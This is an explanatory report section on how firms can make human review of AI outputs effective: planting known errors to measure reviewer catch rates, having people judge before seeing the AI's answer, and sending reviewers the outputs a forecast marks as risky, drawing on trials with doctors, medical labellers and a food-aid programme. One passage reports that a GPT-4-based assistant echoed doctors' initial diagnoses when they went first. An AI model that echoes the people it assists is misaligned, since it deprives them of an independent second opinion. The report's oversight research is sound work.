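A firm can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers changed some of the ratings that AI judges had given to teaching videos, then had education experts review the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

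Experts did not always correct the errors they noticed. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error, hardly more than the 17% when the AI was right. A firm should therefore count the errors its reviewers correct as well as those they notice.

Planted errors also let a firm estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. If a reviewer catches 44 of 100 planted errors and finds 22 real ones in the same work, there were probably about 50 real errors, of which 28 remain. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If the real ones are subtler, more than 28 remain. The firm must also remove every planted error before anyone uses the work.

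Planting errors may also improve review by making errors less rare. Epping and colleagues tested a version of this with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled cell images were cancerous. Participants also saw images with known answers, mixed in with the unlabelled ones, and got immediate feedback on them. Of these feedback images, 20% were cancerous for some participants and 50% for others. Participants who saw more cancerous cells in the feedback images missed fewer in the unlabelled ones, but raised more false alarms.

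The suspicion model gives a rough idea of how many more false alarms planted errors would cause. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the reviewer considers a false alarm as bad as a missed error, the reviewer will catch about one of the 10. Adding 100 planted errors raises the share of wrong outputs to 10%. The reviewer would then catch four or five of the real errors, but would flag about 18 good outputs instead of one or none.

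Epping and colleagues got a better trade-off by asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. They corrected each person's probabilities using the images with known answers, averaged nine people's judgements of each cell, and corrected the average in the same way. When 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, this method missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3% of the others. A majority vote of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28%. The method needs nine people per item, and nobody in the study reviewed AI output, so a firm would have to test whether it works for invoices.

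Extra reviewers without such a correction may not help. In the student experiment, when only 10% of cells were cancerous, a majority vote of seven students missed more of the cancerous cells than a single student did, because most students were missing them individually. The two-person rule in Article 14 avoids this problem because either person can block a match. If each person missed 51% of wrong matches independently, both would miss only 26%, but in practice the figure will tend to be higher because they will often miss the same ones.

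### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Someone who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's can't anchor on it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4 in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). Some doctors saw the AI's analysis of a case before giving their own, and others gave theirs first. In both groups the AI then compared the two opinions, and the doctors could revise their answers.

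Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they judged the case before seeing the AI's answer, and 85% when they saw the AI's answer first. The three-point difference could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher.

Judging first therefore showed no benefit in this trial. One likely reason is that the AI alone scored as well as any group, so doctors had more to gain from following it than resisting it. The trial included no planted errors, and judging first might help more with a system that is often wrong.

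The order also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI went first. The AI was apparently anchoring on the doctor's diagnoses. A firm that wants two independent opinions needs to keep each from the other until both are finished, which means the person has to do the whole job.

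### Sending reviewers the risky cases

A forecast can help a reviewer catch more errors while checking fewer outputs, because errors are more common among the outputs it identifies as risky. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 200 have a 21% risk of error and 800 have a 1% risk. A reviewer who checks all 1,000 without knowing which are risky faces an error rate of 5% and, in the suspicion model with *R* = 1, catches about 16 of the 50 errors. A reviewer who checks only the risky 200 faces an error rate of 21% and catches about 27.

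Some experimental evidence supports giving reviewers a forecast. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial similar to the one in Pakistan, with 72 doctors and flawed ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, both based on ratings by three other models. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

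The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure, so it doesn't show that a warning about a particular case helps on its own. Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall benefit from showing people an AI's confidence. The three models may also make some of the same errors as ChatGPT and so mark those errors with a green light.

How much review a system needs also depends on how well someone can pick out its failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

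The errors that the forecast misses are among the outputs nobody reviews. In the example, those 800 outputs contain eight errors, and a reviewer who read them all would probably catch only one. Someone still has to check some of them, because the forecast may be wrong about the risk. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the American food-aid programme, with AI flagging payments for staff to correct. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met their error target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 met it when staff also did ordinary reviews of other cases. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, reviewing flagged cases alone was enough for only 21 jurisdictions, because the AI could not detect some kinds of error.
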